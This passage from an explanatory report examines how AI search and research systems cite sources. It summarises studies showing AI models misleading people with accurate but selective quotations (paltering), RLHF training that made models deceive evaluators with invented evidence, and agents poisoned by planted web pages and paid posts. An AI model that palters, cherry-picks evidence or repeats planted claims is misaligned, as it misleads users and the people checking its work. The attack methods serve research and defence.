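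Agnoli and colleagues compared the medical overviews with the top five results, which is about as far as people tend to read. They also scored individual pages instead of whole sites. The pages the AI cited scored slightly lower on four of six criteria, including whether a page had an identifiable expert or institution behind it and whether it disclosed conflicts of interest. The overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and less on academic health systems and government services.

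AI Overviews therefore seem to cite better sites than a random link from the first page, but sites about as good as, or slightly worse than, those a person would probably have opened. Xu and colleagues found that a source's quality was largely independent of whether it supported the claim, so a link to a respected newspaper gives little assurance that the article contains the claim.

### What a matched quotation guarantees

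Quotations make checking faster because the reader has less to read and software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the document it searches. GopherCite and Anthropic's citation feature both have this check built in. The check rules out invented quotations and catches even trivial changes. For example, the AI checker tested by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found a human-written brief that had "jurisdiction over" where the original had "jurisdiction of".

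But matching tests only the text inside quotation marks. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal points. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted to revising the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations. The corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Quotation-matching software would have passed those descriptions because they were no longer in quotation marks.

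A match also doesn't show that the document is genuine or that the passage is enough to establish the claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, most of the clinical claims were not fully supported by their attached quotations, even though the quotations were word for word. An accurate quotation can also mislead when the surrounding text changes its meaning.

### Citations added after the answer

A language model can write an answer from what it learned in training and then search for pages that support it. A cited page may therefore support a claim without having had any part in producing it, even though a link beside a sentence suggests that the system read the page first.

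A supporting page is useful to a checker whether the system found it before or after answering. But it is weaker evidence if the system searched specifically for support, because such a search will often succeed even when the claim is false, as with the ten studies of the migraine drug. The checker also learns little about how the system reached its answer, and so little about whether to trust claims that have no link.

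A model can find support for a claim after the claim is written, as the second model in *Verifiable by Construction* did for many claims whose original quotations were inadequate. It is harder to tell from outside whether ordinary products work this way, but the medical audit offers some indirect evidence. Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews against criteria that doctors had written for each question, and found no relation between an overview's score and the share of its statements that its sources supported. Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39.2%.

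We would expect this if Gemini, the model behind the overviews, answered mostly from memory and added links later. Agnoli and colleagues raise this possibility but note that they cannot use their data to separate it from others, such as sources that are themselves out of date. Omissions could also explain the result, since 89% of the lost accuracy points were for missing content rather than false statements, and a well-supported answer can easily leave things out. Agnoli and colleagues suggest comparing Gemini's answers with and without search. Another test would be to alter a cited page before the system reads it and see whether the claim changes.

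An unsupported statement is not necessarily false. Many of the unsupported medical statements in the same result may have been correct, but the links gave readers no way to confirm them.

### How well automated checkers perform

Few people have time to compare a dozen claims with eight pages, so developers have built models that do it for them. These models are often tested on LLM-AggreFact, a set of 29,320 claims from 11 collections, each paired with a document and a human judgment of whether the document supports it. The usual score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that the model accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%.

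The best systems scored just under 80% in November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell one of them, reported 79.51% for their product, GauntletScore, and 79.45% for its nearest competitor. GauntletScore, which combines the judgments of three models, accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of the three models, used alone, accepted 89.1% of supported claims but caught only 66.6% of unsupported ones.

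How useful GauntletScore is depends on how many claims are unsupported. Suppose its rates held for 100 claims of which 11 were unsupported, as in the general audit of AI Overviews. It would flag about 25 claims, but only eight or nine of those would be unsupported. Of the 75 or so claims it passed, two or three would be unsupported, about 3%. If 43 of the 100 were unsupported, as in the corrected medical estimate, most of the flags would be right, but about 17% of the claims it passed would still lack support.

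Checkers can be more accurate on the claims where they are most confident. When two of GauntletScore's models both rated a claim as supported with high confidence, they were right 98.7% of the time, but only a fifth of the claims could be settled this way. Results were weakest on harder material. On news summaries that were mostly accurate but might contain one wrong detail, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while one of its models alone caught 21. On questions chosen by experts, all the leading systems scored only about 60%.

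## How do accurate quotations mislead, and does training on human approval encourage it?

Suppose a migraine trial report says that patients taking the drug "had fewer attacks in the first month, but the difference had disappeared by the third". An AI could quote only the first seven words. Software would find them in the report and verify the quotation, and many readers would conclude that the drug works.

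Cutting a passage from its context like this is fairly easy to detect, because the missing words are right next to the quotation. Other misleading uses of accurate quotations can't be seen on any single page the AI cites. The AI can omit contrary evidence from another document, put true facts in an order that suggests a link between them, or cite several pages that all repeat one source.

### Paltering

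Psychologists use the term "paltering" for misleading people with true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone selling a car that twice failed to start in the past year. If a buyer asks whether the car has ever had problems, a seller who says "never" is lying. A seller who palters might truthfully reply that the car drives very smoothly and started without trouble last week in freezing weather. Paltering also differs from staying silent, because the seller actively gives the buyer a reason to believe something false.

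An AI can mislead with true statements in the same way. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that described a fund's strong historical returns but omitted its high risks.

Rogers and colleagues tested how well paltering works in face-to-face negotiations with 80 students. Each student played a landowner, and a trained assistant played the buyer. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development, which the buyer always planned. When the student asked about the buyer's plans, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered by saying "We have only ever developed residential property before."

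| Buyer's answer | Sellers who thought the plan was commercial | Average lowest price the seller would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.64 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.46 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.23 million |

The true statement misled sellers about as well as the lie, and the small differences were not statistically significant. Sellers trusted the buyer about equally in all three groups until they learned the real plan. They then rated buyers who had paltered about as dishonest as those who had lied. The students could not look up the buyer's plans, so the results apply best to a reader who does not look beyond what the AI provides.

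One of the authors, Francesca Gino, later faced accusations of fabricating data in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* page, where the co-authors record who collected the data, three of them report that Gino helped collect data only for a preliminary survey of executives, and the fourth did not know.

A person who palters, or misleads with true statements, usually knows that the impression they create is false. It is harder to say whether an AI knows this, but the reader gets the same false impression either way.

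### True facts in a suggestive order

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, built a system that misleads by arranging true fragments. They call the system Generative Montage, after the film technique of creating meaning by placing shots side by side. It starts with a rumour and a collection of Twitter posts about the same news event, from which the researchers had removed any post that stated the rumour. One model, GPT-4.1-mini, then plays three roles:

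1. The Writer selects material from the posts and drafts an account that makes the rumour plausible without presenting it as fact.
2. The Editor splits the account into short posts and orders them, putting suggestive details first and clarifying ones later.
3. The Director checks the work of both against the original posts, and sends it back if a detail is unsupported or the result is not suggestive enough.

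Another AI then reads the finished posts and reports what it concludes. The researchers show it the rumour only after it has reported, and ask whether the posts support it.

One rumour claimed that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was the first victim of the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. The posts mentioned Merabet at the scene as the attack began, then a hashtag with his name, then reports of his death. None gave the order of the deaths, but the reading model inferred from the sequence that Merabet was killed first. In posts about a siege at a Sydney café, a count of 13 people appeared close to reports of hostages, and the model concluded that there were 13 hostages.

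Hu and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours from six events. Twelve of the models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. The study tested only AI models, so it does not show how often people would make the same mistake. Many of the models were small or fairly old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. The rumours included both false and unverified claims, so a model that accepted one had gone beyond its evidence but was not always wrong.

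How the system composed the posts seems to have mattered a lot. Models accepted 77.0% of the Charlie Hebdo rumours when the system used the full procedure, but only 26.8% when it used a single prompt. The full procedure also used more model calls and different prompts, so the order of the posts can explain only part of the gap.

In a separate test, Hu and colleagues identified the post that, when shown alone, most increased each model's belief in the rumour. Deleting that post reversed the model's acceptance of the rumour in 15.5% of the feeds, while deleting another post at random did so in 4.8%. But inserting the same post into ordinary coverage of the event did not consistently increase belief. Its effect depended on the posts around it, so a checker who verified each post separately could easily miss the problem.

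One possible defence is to check whether any single source directly establishes the claim. Hu and colleagues built an automatic version of this check, which warned four models when the posts promoted a claim that no single post established. They also let the models answer "uncertain". Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points, but the best model with the warning was right only 76.8% of the time, and a model that rejected every claim would have been right 66% of the time because two-thirds of the test claims were rumours. The check would also raise doubts about many true claims, because no single post established the claim in 61% of the feeds built around true claims.

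### Several copies of one source

Readers may take three pages that agree as three pieces of evidence, even if two of them copied the third. In the earlier ten-study example, three favourable studies drawn at random raised the probability of the claim from 50% to 84%. If the three were instead articles about the same favourable study, the probability should rise only to 64%.

Asking several AI systems does not solve this if they all read the same material, because their agreement may look like corroboration but adds no new evidence. Hu and colleagues had five AI analysts read each set of posts and accepted a rumour if at least three endorsed it. The majority still accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge model given the posts and all five analysts' reports accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%.

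Shared assumptions can be much harder to find than shared sources, which are easy to spot when one article cites another. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, imagine an AI that writes ten papers, each giving evidence that the next AI model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong. A reader who counts them as ten independent results will be far too confident.

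Bowkis and colleagues also consider asking an AI to pick out a few key papers, so that there is less evidence to combine. They point out that the reader must then trust the AI's judgment about which papers matter most.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories with accurate claims

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that an AI can mislead people with mostly accurate claims. It reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory. An AI fact-checker with web access judged about nine in ten of the theories false.

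The standard version of GPT-4o raised belief in a theory by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against it. In the next experiment, Costello and colleagues told the same model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against the theories still lowered belief by about as much as before, 11.0 points, but arguing for them raised belief by only 4.6 points.

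Part of the drop came from the chatbot not really trying to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was told to. In these conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it started presenting accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as it was without the accuracy instruction.

Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to paltering. The chatbot could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context, or place true claims side by side so that they implied something false. They distinguish the "local" truth of each statement from the "global" truth of the conclusion, and suggest the two may be only weakly related.

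The fact-checker still rated 5.9% of the chatbot's claims for the theories as false, down from 22.8% without the instruction, and these false claims may account for some of the persuasion. But belief rose by 5.1 points even in the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy. Paltering therefore seems likely to explain much of the remaining effect, although the researchers did the analysis by accuracy after seeing the results.

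In the last experiment, Costello and colleagues used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14 points, because it usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. Claude had the largest effect, even though only 40.7% of its claims for the theories were false, compared with 88.6% of Gemini's. The models differ in many ways, but this suggests that making more false claims does not necessarily make an AI more persuasive.

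A second conversation that corrected the chatbot's false claims brought average belief below where it had started. A similar correction would probably be harder to write if the chatbot had made only true claims, because it would have to supply what the chatbot left out instead of rebutting false statements.

### One-sided verdicts on two-sided evidence

A model can also read evidence on both sides and report only one side. Xu (2026) tested this in *Cherry-pick Override* with AVeriTeC, a collection of claims for which human annotators had gathered evidence and chosen a verdict. Four AI judges received each claim with all its evidence. They could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted, or was not enough to decide.

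Annotators had labelled 150 of the claims as conflicting. The judges gave a one-sided verdict on 21.3% to 48.0% of them, even though the prompt told them not to and included three worked examples of the right answer. With a prompt that only briefly described the four options, the range was 59% to 64%.

The judges could often identify the conflicting evidence when asked about it. Xu showed them the same evidence in a new conversation and asked whether it contained important material on both sides, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. The test was too unreliable to interpret for the other two judges. A reader who saw only the verdict and its supporting quotations would not know that the model could also have quoted evidence against the verdict.

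These percentages depend heavily on the dataset's label, "Conflicting Evidence/Cherrypicking", which covers both claims that are partly true but misleading and claims with conflicting evidence. One claim with this label is that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caution about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models classified the claim as refuted, with an average confidence of 96%. That answer omits a warning that matters to some patients, but many people would consider it a fair verdict on the general claim.

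It is also unclear how consistently people apply the label. AVeriTeC reports substantial agreement between annotators overall but gives no separate figure for conflicting claims. Xu asked two reviewers to judge 20 claims as a trial for an independent audit. One reviewer thought the evidence conflicted on three claims and the other on two, with no claim in common. Xu did not complete the audit, so the figures measure how often the judges disagreed with the dataset, which may differ from how often they were wrong.

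The judges were also often too decisive when annotators had found the evidence insufficient, so the problem may be a general tendency to give a definite answer. Xu mentions a possible cause that Kalai and colleagues suggested in 2025. If training and tests give no more credit for admitting uncertainty than for a wrong answer, a model does better by guessing. Xu did not test this explanation.

### Does training on human approval make models more misleading?

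Hu and colleagues designed a system to mislead, and Costello and colleagues instructed theirs to persuade. Their experiments show what models can do on request, but not whether ordinary training encourages the same behaviour. The WebGPT team warned that it might, because human ratings could reward cherry-picked references.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provided the first controlled evidence that training on human approval can encourage a model to mislead people. The researchers trained a small language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. They then trained it further with RLHF, using one of two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from the preferences of users on Chatbot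 Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots.

To measure the effect, Wen and colleagues recruited 35 people with experience of reading and question answering. Each saw a passage, a question, two possible answers, and the model's choice and argument. They had three minutes to choose an answer, earned twice as much if they were correct, and did not know whether the argument came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers ran a similar experiment on programming, with a different 7-billion-parameter model and ten students who had ten minutes to test each program.

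| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions; Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming; two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the models' outputs after RLHF, but the share that was correct barely changed. With the first reward model, the evaluators' error rate on questions rose to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

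Wen and colleagues then read the arguments and the evaluators' comments to see what had changed. The model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but did so more convincingly after. It also picked fragments from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which made the error hard to catch even for evaluators who checked the passage. Its arguments became more consistent, and their mistakes about cause and effect more subtle.

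In one case, the question was what would happen if funds were redirected towards open-access journals. The model argued that publishers would receive more money and supported this by quoting statistics on how much open access would add to national economies. Wen and colleagues describe the statistics as fabricated. Even real figures of this kind would not have shown that publishers would gain. The evaluator still agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

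The experiment shows that RLHF made wrong answers more persuasive and that selective quotation was one of the model's tactics. It does not show how much of the increase in persuasiveness came from selection, because the researchers did not count how often the model used each tactic.

### How far do the results generalise?

Evaluators had only three minutes, and people with more time might have caught more errors. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. But the limit is not unrealistic for RLHF, because Wen and colleagues note that much human feedback comes from anonymous users who may spend only about a minute on a comparison.

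Neither unusual gullibility among the evaluators nor reduced effort after RLHF explains the results well. On the question task, error rates rose for more than 70% of the evaluators, and the evaluators used the full three minutes in both conditions. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests.

More importantly, the models were small and the rewards were poor guides to correctness. When a model can't easily improve its answers, becoming more persuasive may be an easier way to earn a higher reward. Wen and colleagues tested this by rewarding models for correctness instead. The models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the misleading answers, and that raters who could recognise correct answers would create much less pressure to mislead.

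Liang and colleagues studied paltering more directly, in a simulated shop. A customer could see only the prices of three products and had to ask an AI assistant about their features. The researchers trained two small Llama models to maximise the customer's immediate satisfaction, then had another AI label their replies. Satisfaction rose, but paltering also rose, by 57.8%, and the models told more outright falsehoods. When the cheapest product lacked the feature the customer wanted, one model claimed 11.8% of the time before training that the product had it, and 67.9% of the time afterwards.

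The training apparently did not make the models much worse at judging what was true. Liang and colleagues estimated each model's beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to different answers, and found that training mainly changed how closely its statements followed those beliefs. They also estimated how much paltering reduced the value customers got from their purchases. On a numerical scale, this loss grew from 0.49 before training to 0.89 after, while the loss from unsupported claims stayed about the same.

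This is a fairly extreme test of human approval, because customers judged the assistant before they could find out whether the product met their needs. The effects were much smaller elsewhere, with paltering rising by 7.9% on a collection of general assistant tasks and 4.1% on political questions. The labels were also somewhat uncertain. The AI that assigned them matched the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but the raters often disagreed with each other about what counted as misleading.

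Prompts can also increase paltering. Without further training, GPT-4o-mini paltered 9.7 percentage points more often when Liang and colleagues told it to serve both a user and a company with conflicting interests. Asking it to reason step by step before answering increased paltering by 11.5 points.

The two studies show that rewarding approval can make a model more misleading when raters cannot easily tell what is true. Neither study compared a current commercial system before and after RLHF, so they do not show how much this happens in products people use today.

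### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that training on human approval concentrates a system's errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. They focus on AI systems that do safety research, and they do not assume that the systems are trying to deceive anyone. Reviewers reward work that looks correct, so training removes the kinds of errors they notice. It does little to remove the errors they miss, and may encourage those that make the work more convincing.

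Suppose a system's reports contain 100 errors and reviewers would catch 80 of them. If training removes all 80, the reports are much better, but reviewers will miss the remaining 20. Passing review is then weaker evidence that a particular report is sound than the improved quality might suggest. The same could happen with quotations if training removes the obviously irrelevant ones and leaves the misleading ones.

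In Wen and colleagues' experiments, unlike in this example, the models gave about as many wrong answers after training as before, but people accepted more of them.

Human researchers also want to convince reviewers, so their work has some of the same problem. Bowkis and colleagues think it is worse for AI because training optimises more strongly for approval, and because an AI may make mistakes that human reviewers do not know to look for. They acknowledge that many errors by current models are still relatively easy to catch. Their argument is about what may happen as the work gets harder to check, and they did not test it experimentally.

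In most fields, later experiments or practical failures can expose an error that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about judging whether a powerful new AI is safe, because the failure that exposes a mistake could be catastrophic. The risk is lower where developers can reward a model for results they can verify, such as a correct proof. Developers would need raters who can tell whether the wider evidence supports an answer backed by selected quotations.

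## What if the sources themselves were planted?

An outsider can change an AI system's answers without access to the system. They publish or edit a page, the system's search returns it, and the system repeats its content with a link. A poisoned source is a page that someone planted or altered for this purpose.

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a consumer-protection investigation, televised in March 2026, that invented a fitness tracker called the "Apollo-9" and put fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices when asked to recommend a smart health bracelet.

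Those chatbots may have faithfully summarised search results that an outsider had corrupted. A different system might find ten genuine reviews of a real tracker and cite only the three that favour it. In both cases, the checker sees a recommendation and a link to a page that supports it.

Training a system to report contrary evidence would reduce cherry-picking, but it may not help against planted sources, because nobody is likely to have written a critical review of a product that doesn't exist. Even a random sample of the available evidence could consist of planted reviews.

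### Retrieved, cited and repeated

A planted passage has to get through several stages to affect an answer. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov measured these stages separately in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). They gave three open research agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and local restaurants. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where anyone can post, such as Reddit and YouTube. Different questions on a topic often led to the same pages, so one altered page could affect many answers.

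The poisoning was simulated without changing the live web. Software intercepted the search results and added a short sentence promoting an invented product or service to one frequently retrieved page per topic.

| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Share citing it, once retrieved | Share naming the invented product, once retrieved | Share of all reports naming it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
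| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 100% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 72.5% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 60.0% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text, and others have repeated this. In the detailed results, those figures are the share of reports that named the invented product when the agent had retrieved the page, and the citation rates were higher.

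The agents also repeated planted text when they received whole discussion threads, where it made up less than 4% of the retrieved words. Once an agent had retrieved the text, 30% to 53% of the reports named the product. The rate also varied by subject. After retrieval, an invented roadside assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may be more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies.

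After an early draft of the paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements reported that people were already trying this on their forum. Zhang and colleagues then simulated the attack on 460 questions about supplements. Co-STORM retrieved the planted text for 99 of them and named a nonexistent compound in 46 reports (10%).

These results come from open systems running GPT-4o-mini, now an old and fairly weak model. Zhang and colleagues did not try to poison commercial agents, because that would have meant publishing false material on the live web. They only counted the agents' citations to user-generated pages, which made up 12.1% of citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% from OpenAI Deep Research. OpenAI's agent may therefore be harder to influence through such pages, but its citations do not include everything it read.

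### Tests on live search services

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, published test material and tracked it through ten live AI search services. Four of the services, including ChatGPT and Perplexity, mainly serve English-speaking users, and six are Chinese. The researchers first asked each service 120 questions and collected 17,211 citations in total. Each service's 20 most-cited sites supplied between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. Of 22 publishing platforms linked to commonly cited sites, 15 had low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting.

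The researchers then published 27 articles on three topics: an invented concept, an opinion on a familiar subject, and an invented product. They gave each article distinctive phrases or numbers that they could trace. Over the next week, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% contained one of these details. Eight of the ten services cited an article about the invented concept.

The rates varied greatly by topic. After a service first cited an article about the invented concept, 62.9% of its answers on that topic cited one and 32.2% repeated a traceable detail. The figures were 18.8% and 3.5% for the opinion, and 36.4% and 4.7% for the invented product. These figures exclude services that never cited the articles, so a typical user would see lower rates.

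Genuine pages on a familiar subject probably reduce the influence of a planted one, although the topics differed in other ways. The experiment didn't measure whether answers presented the details as true, or whether readers believed them.

Companies already sell this kind of visibility. Liu and colleagues paid one of them $14 to promote an invented research topic, and it published 13 posts within half an hour. Within another hour, the Chinese chatbot Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. This single purchase shows that the service can work, but not how often it does.

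### Which publishers AI search cites on politics

The risk depends partly on how hard it is to publish on the sites a system cites. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues examined this in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025), using questions about the positions of five US and nine Japanese political parties. They put each of 280 questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash five times, then sorted the publishers cited in the 4,200 answers by how easy it is to publish there. They classed social media and personal blogs as low-barrier sources, news media and companies as medium, and universities and governments as high, with separate categories for political parties' own websites.

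For Japanese parties, 61% to 63% of citations led to the party's official site. For US parties, the share was 44% for GPT-5 and 27% to 28% for Gemini and Claude. For the rest of their US citations, Gemini relied most on low-barrier sources (30.9% of its US total), while Claude relied most on news media and companies. Low-barrier sources tended to match the wording of the answers less closely, so counting citations may overstate their influence.

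A follow-up paper, *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki, Noguchi and Komatsu, 2026), covered 13 political parties and 3,861 answers. When an answer cited few official sources, the search results behind it also tended to contain few. This suggests the search step contributes more to the problem than the model's choice among the results. Answers about ruling parties relied more on easily published sources than answers about opposition parties. Telling the system about the user's political views and knowledge made little difference.

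Neither study planted pages or looked for planted ones, so they measure exposure, not successful attacks. A source that outsiders cannot easily alter may still be one-sided. For example, a party's website is good evidence of what the party promises but poor evidence of whether its policies work.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a real campaign that may be aimed at AI systems. Its 150 or more websites publish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a European language model. The network published about 3.6 million articles that year. It mostly republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Decoder reports that one of the network's sites had fewer than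 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that the network seemed intended to influence chatbots more than human readers.

It could do so if developers included its articles in training data, or if a chatbot found them when searching the web. Normally, only a web search would give a checker a link to the article.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each in each of two countries, which produced 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

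Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. Their own study is also limited, because it covered only 13 questions on one day and required a yes-or-no answer before any explanation.

Results also varied widely between chatbots. Copilot cited a Pravda site in about a quarter of its answers, and gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited one. Gemini never cited a Pravda site, but gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Most of these answers therefore had no Pravda link that might have warned a reader.

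Alyukov and colleagues think the main cause is "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 answers that cited a Pravda site were about narrow claims that the mainstream press had hardly covered, and no answer to a broad question, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, cited one. The researchers see this pattern as evidence against successful manipulation, because the network republishes material on all kinds of topics and does not seem to target poorly covered ones.

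That argument about the network's strategy is reasonable, but whether or not it is right, someone checking an obscure claim may find that the only pages about it come from the people spreading it. This fits the tests on live search services, where planted articles did best on a concept nobody else had written about.

### Why opening the link does not help

Opening a link can expose an AI that misreported its source, but not a planted page that contains exactly the claim in the answer. The quotation will match when software checks it, and the page will pass an audit of whether cited pages support their claims. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this "citation laundering" in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, because the poisoned source gains credibility from appearing in a well-referenced report. A planted page may even support the claim better than a genuine one, since its author can write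 it to fit the question.

Planted sources may be hard to recognize as fake, even for experts. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI models write evidence for false claims and revise it until it no longer conflicted with well-known facts. Experts in the relevant fields judged 89.5% of the examples they rated to be credible. The evidence also persuaded AI models. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5's average belief in the subtlest false claims rose from 1.9 to 3.9. The models judged only the evidence they were given, so we can infer little from this result about what they would do if they could search further.

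The page a person opens may differ from the one the system read. Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after 11 days, but some services kept citing them until the test ended four days later. A website can also show one version of a page to an AI agent and another to a human visitor. Luo and colleagues surveyed 34 papers on the security of research agents and found no study of this practice.

### Planted pages that seem to confirm each other

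A reader who distrusts one page may look for a second that agrees with it. But someone who can plant one page can usually plant several, and can make them cite one another or the same invented test. Their agreement then looks like independent confirmation, even though every page has the same author.

A checker draws three studies of the migraine drug at random, and all three are favourable. If all three are genuine, the probability that the drug works rises from 50% to 84%, as before. If there is instead a 10% chance that one person planted every study in the sample, and would have done so whether or not the drug worked, the probability rises to only 72%. Ten favourable studies out of ten would leave it at about 56%. Even a drug that works would rarely produce ten favourable results in a row, so beyond a certain point, more agreement is better evidence of planting than of the claim.

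Bi and colleagues tested ten AI agents on 120 shopping questions in a simulated web of 72,039 real pages and 770 planted ones. The planted pages promoted invented brands with a bare assertion, within an ordinary-looking guide or review, or with apparent corroboration such as ratings, certificates and test reports. The number of planted pages was the same for all three approaches.

| How the planted pages presented the brand | Agents found independent evidence | Agents recommended the brand |
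|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | 17.1% | 28.6% |
| Ordinary-looking guide or review | 17.1% | 36.3% |
| Apparent corroboration | 17.2% | 38.6% |

These figures cover runs in which the agent had been warned about manipulation in its instructions and encountered a planted page. The agents found independent evidence equally often in all three conditions, so less checking does not explain why they recommended the corroborated brands more. They were also worse at recognising unreliable evidence when it was corroborated. The pattern did not hold for every agent, and some did worst with the ordinary-looking guides.

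The warning helped. Without it, the agents found independent evidence only about 2% of the time, and they recommended the brands more often overall. But the warning also increased the text they processed by about a quarter on average, and all ten agents gave slightly less useful answers with it.

### Filtering by publisher, origin and date

The simplest defence is to exclude publishers with a bad record. The developers of TildeOpen removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from their training data. A list like this only covers sites that someone has already identified. It can also miss impostors. Mochizuki and colleagues mention the "Doppelganger" operation, which created more than 700 fake news sites, many of which copied the designs of real outlets. Excluding publishers also doesn't stop someone from adding a comment on a reputable site.

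Excluding all user-generated sites would keep out the comments, but it would also remove firsthand accounts that may not exist elsewhere. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such sites, Co-STORM used 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5. An AI grader's average score for its reports barely changed, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the researchers doubt that the score reflects the loss of firsthand accounts. For a question about how to cancel a subscription, a forum may well be more useful than the company's own site.

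Screening individual passages is more selective, but takes more computation. Zhang and colleagues estimated that having a model check every retrieved page would increase model calls by 33% to 61%. Filters that look for unnatural text take less computation but did poorly, because the planted passages read more smoothly than ordinary posts.

Another approach is to trace claims to a common origin and count each origin once. Fifty Pravda sites that republish one state media article would then count as one source, and nobody would have to prove bad intent. Copied text is fairly easy to find, but it is harder to link pages that use different wording and different invented evidence. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for groups of posts that appear at nearly the same time, or accounts that suddenly change subject. They have not tested how many planted pages this would catch or how many genuine ones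 it would flag. Luo and colleagues tested a defence that labels where evidence came from. The labels kept reports useful, but attackers could get around them by spreading material across several sites.

A system could also give less weight to a page that appeared only hours ago, such as the one Doubao cited. But this would also give less weight to new reports of real events, and it would miss a new comment on an old page unless the system dated each passage separately. If the system saved a dated copy of each page it read, a checker could see what it saw even if the live page had since changed or disappeared, but would still need to find out whether the content was true.

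## Do people open the sources and notice bad ones?

A citation helps readers check an answer only if they open it, and most people don't. In browsing data from March 2025, people clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Experiments suggest that citations make people trust an answer slightly more, and that people often don't notice when a citation is broken or irrelevant.

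### How often people click

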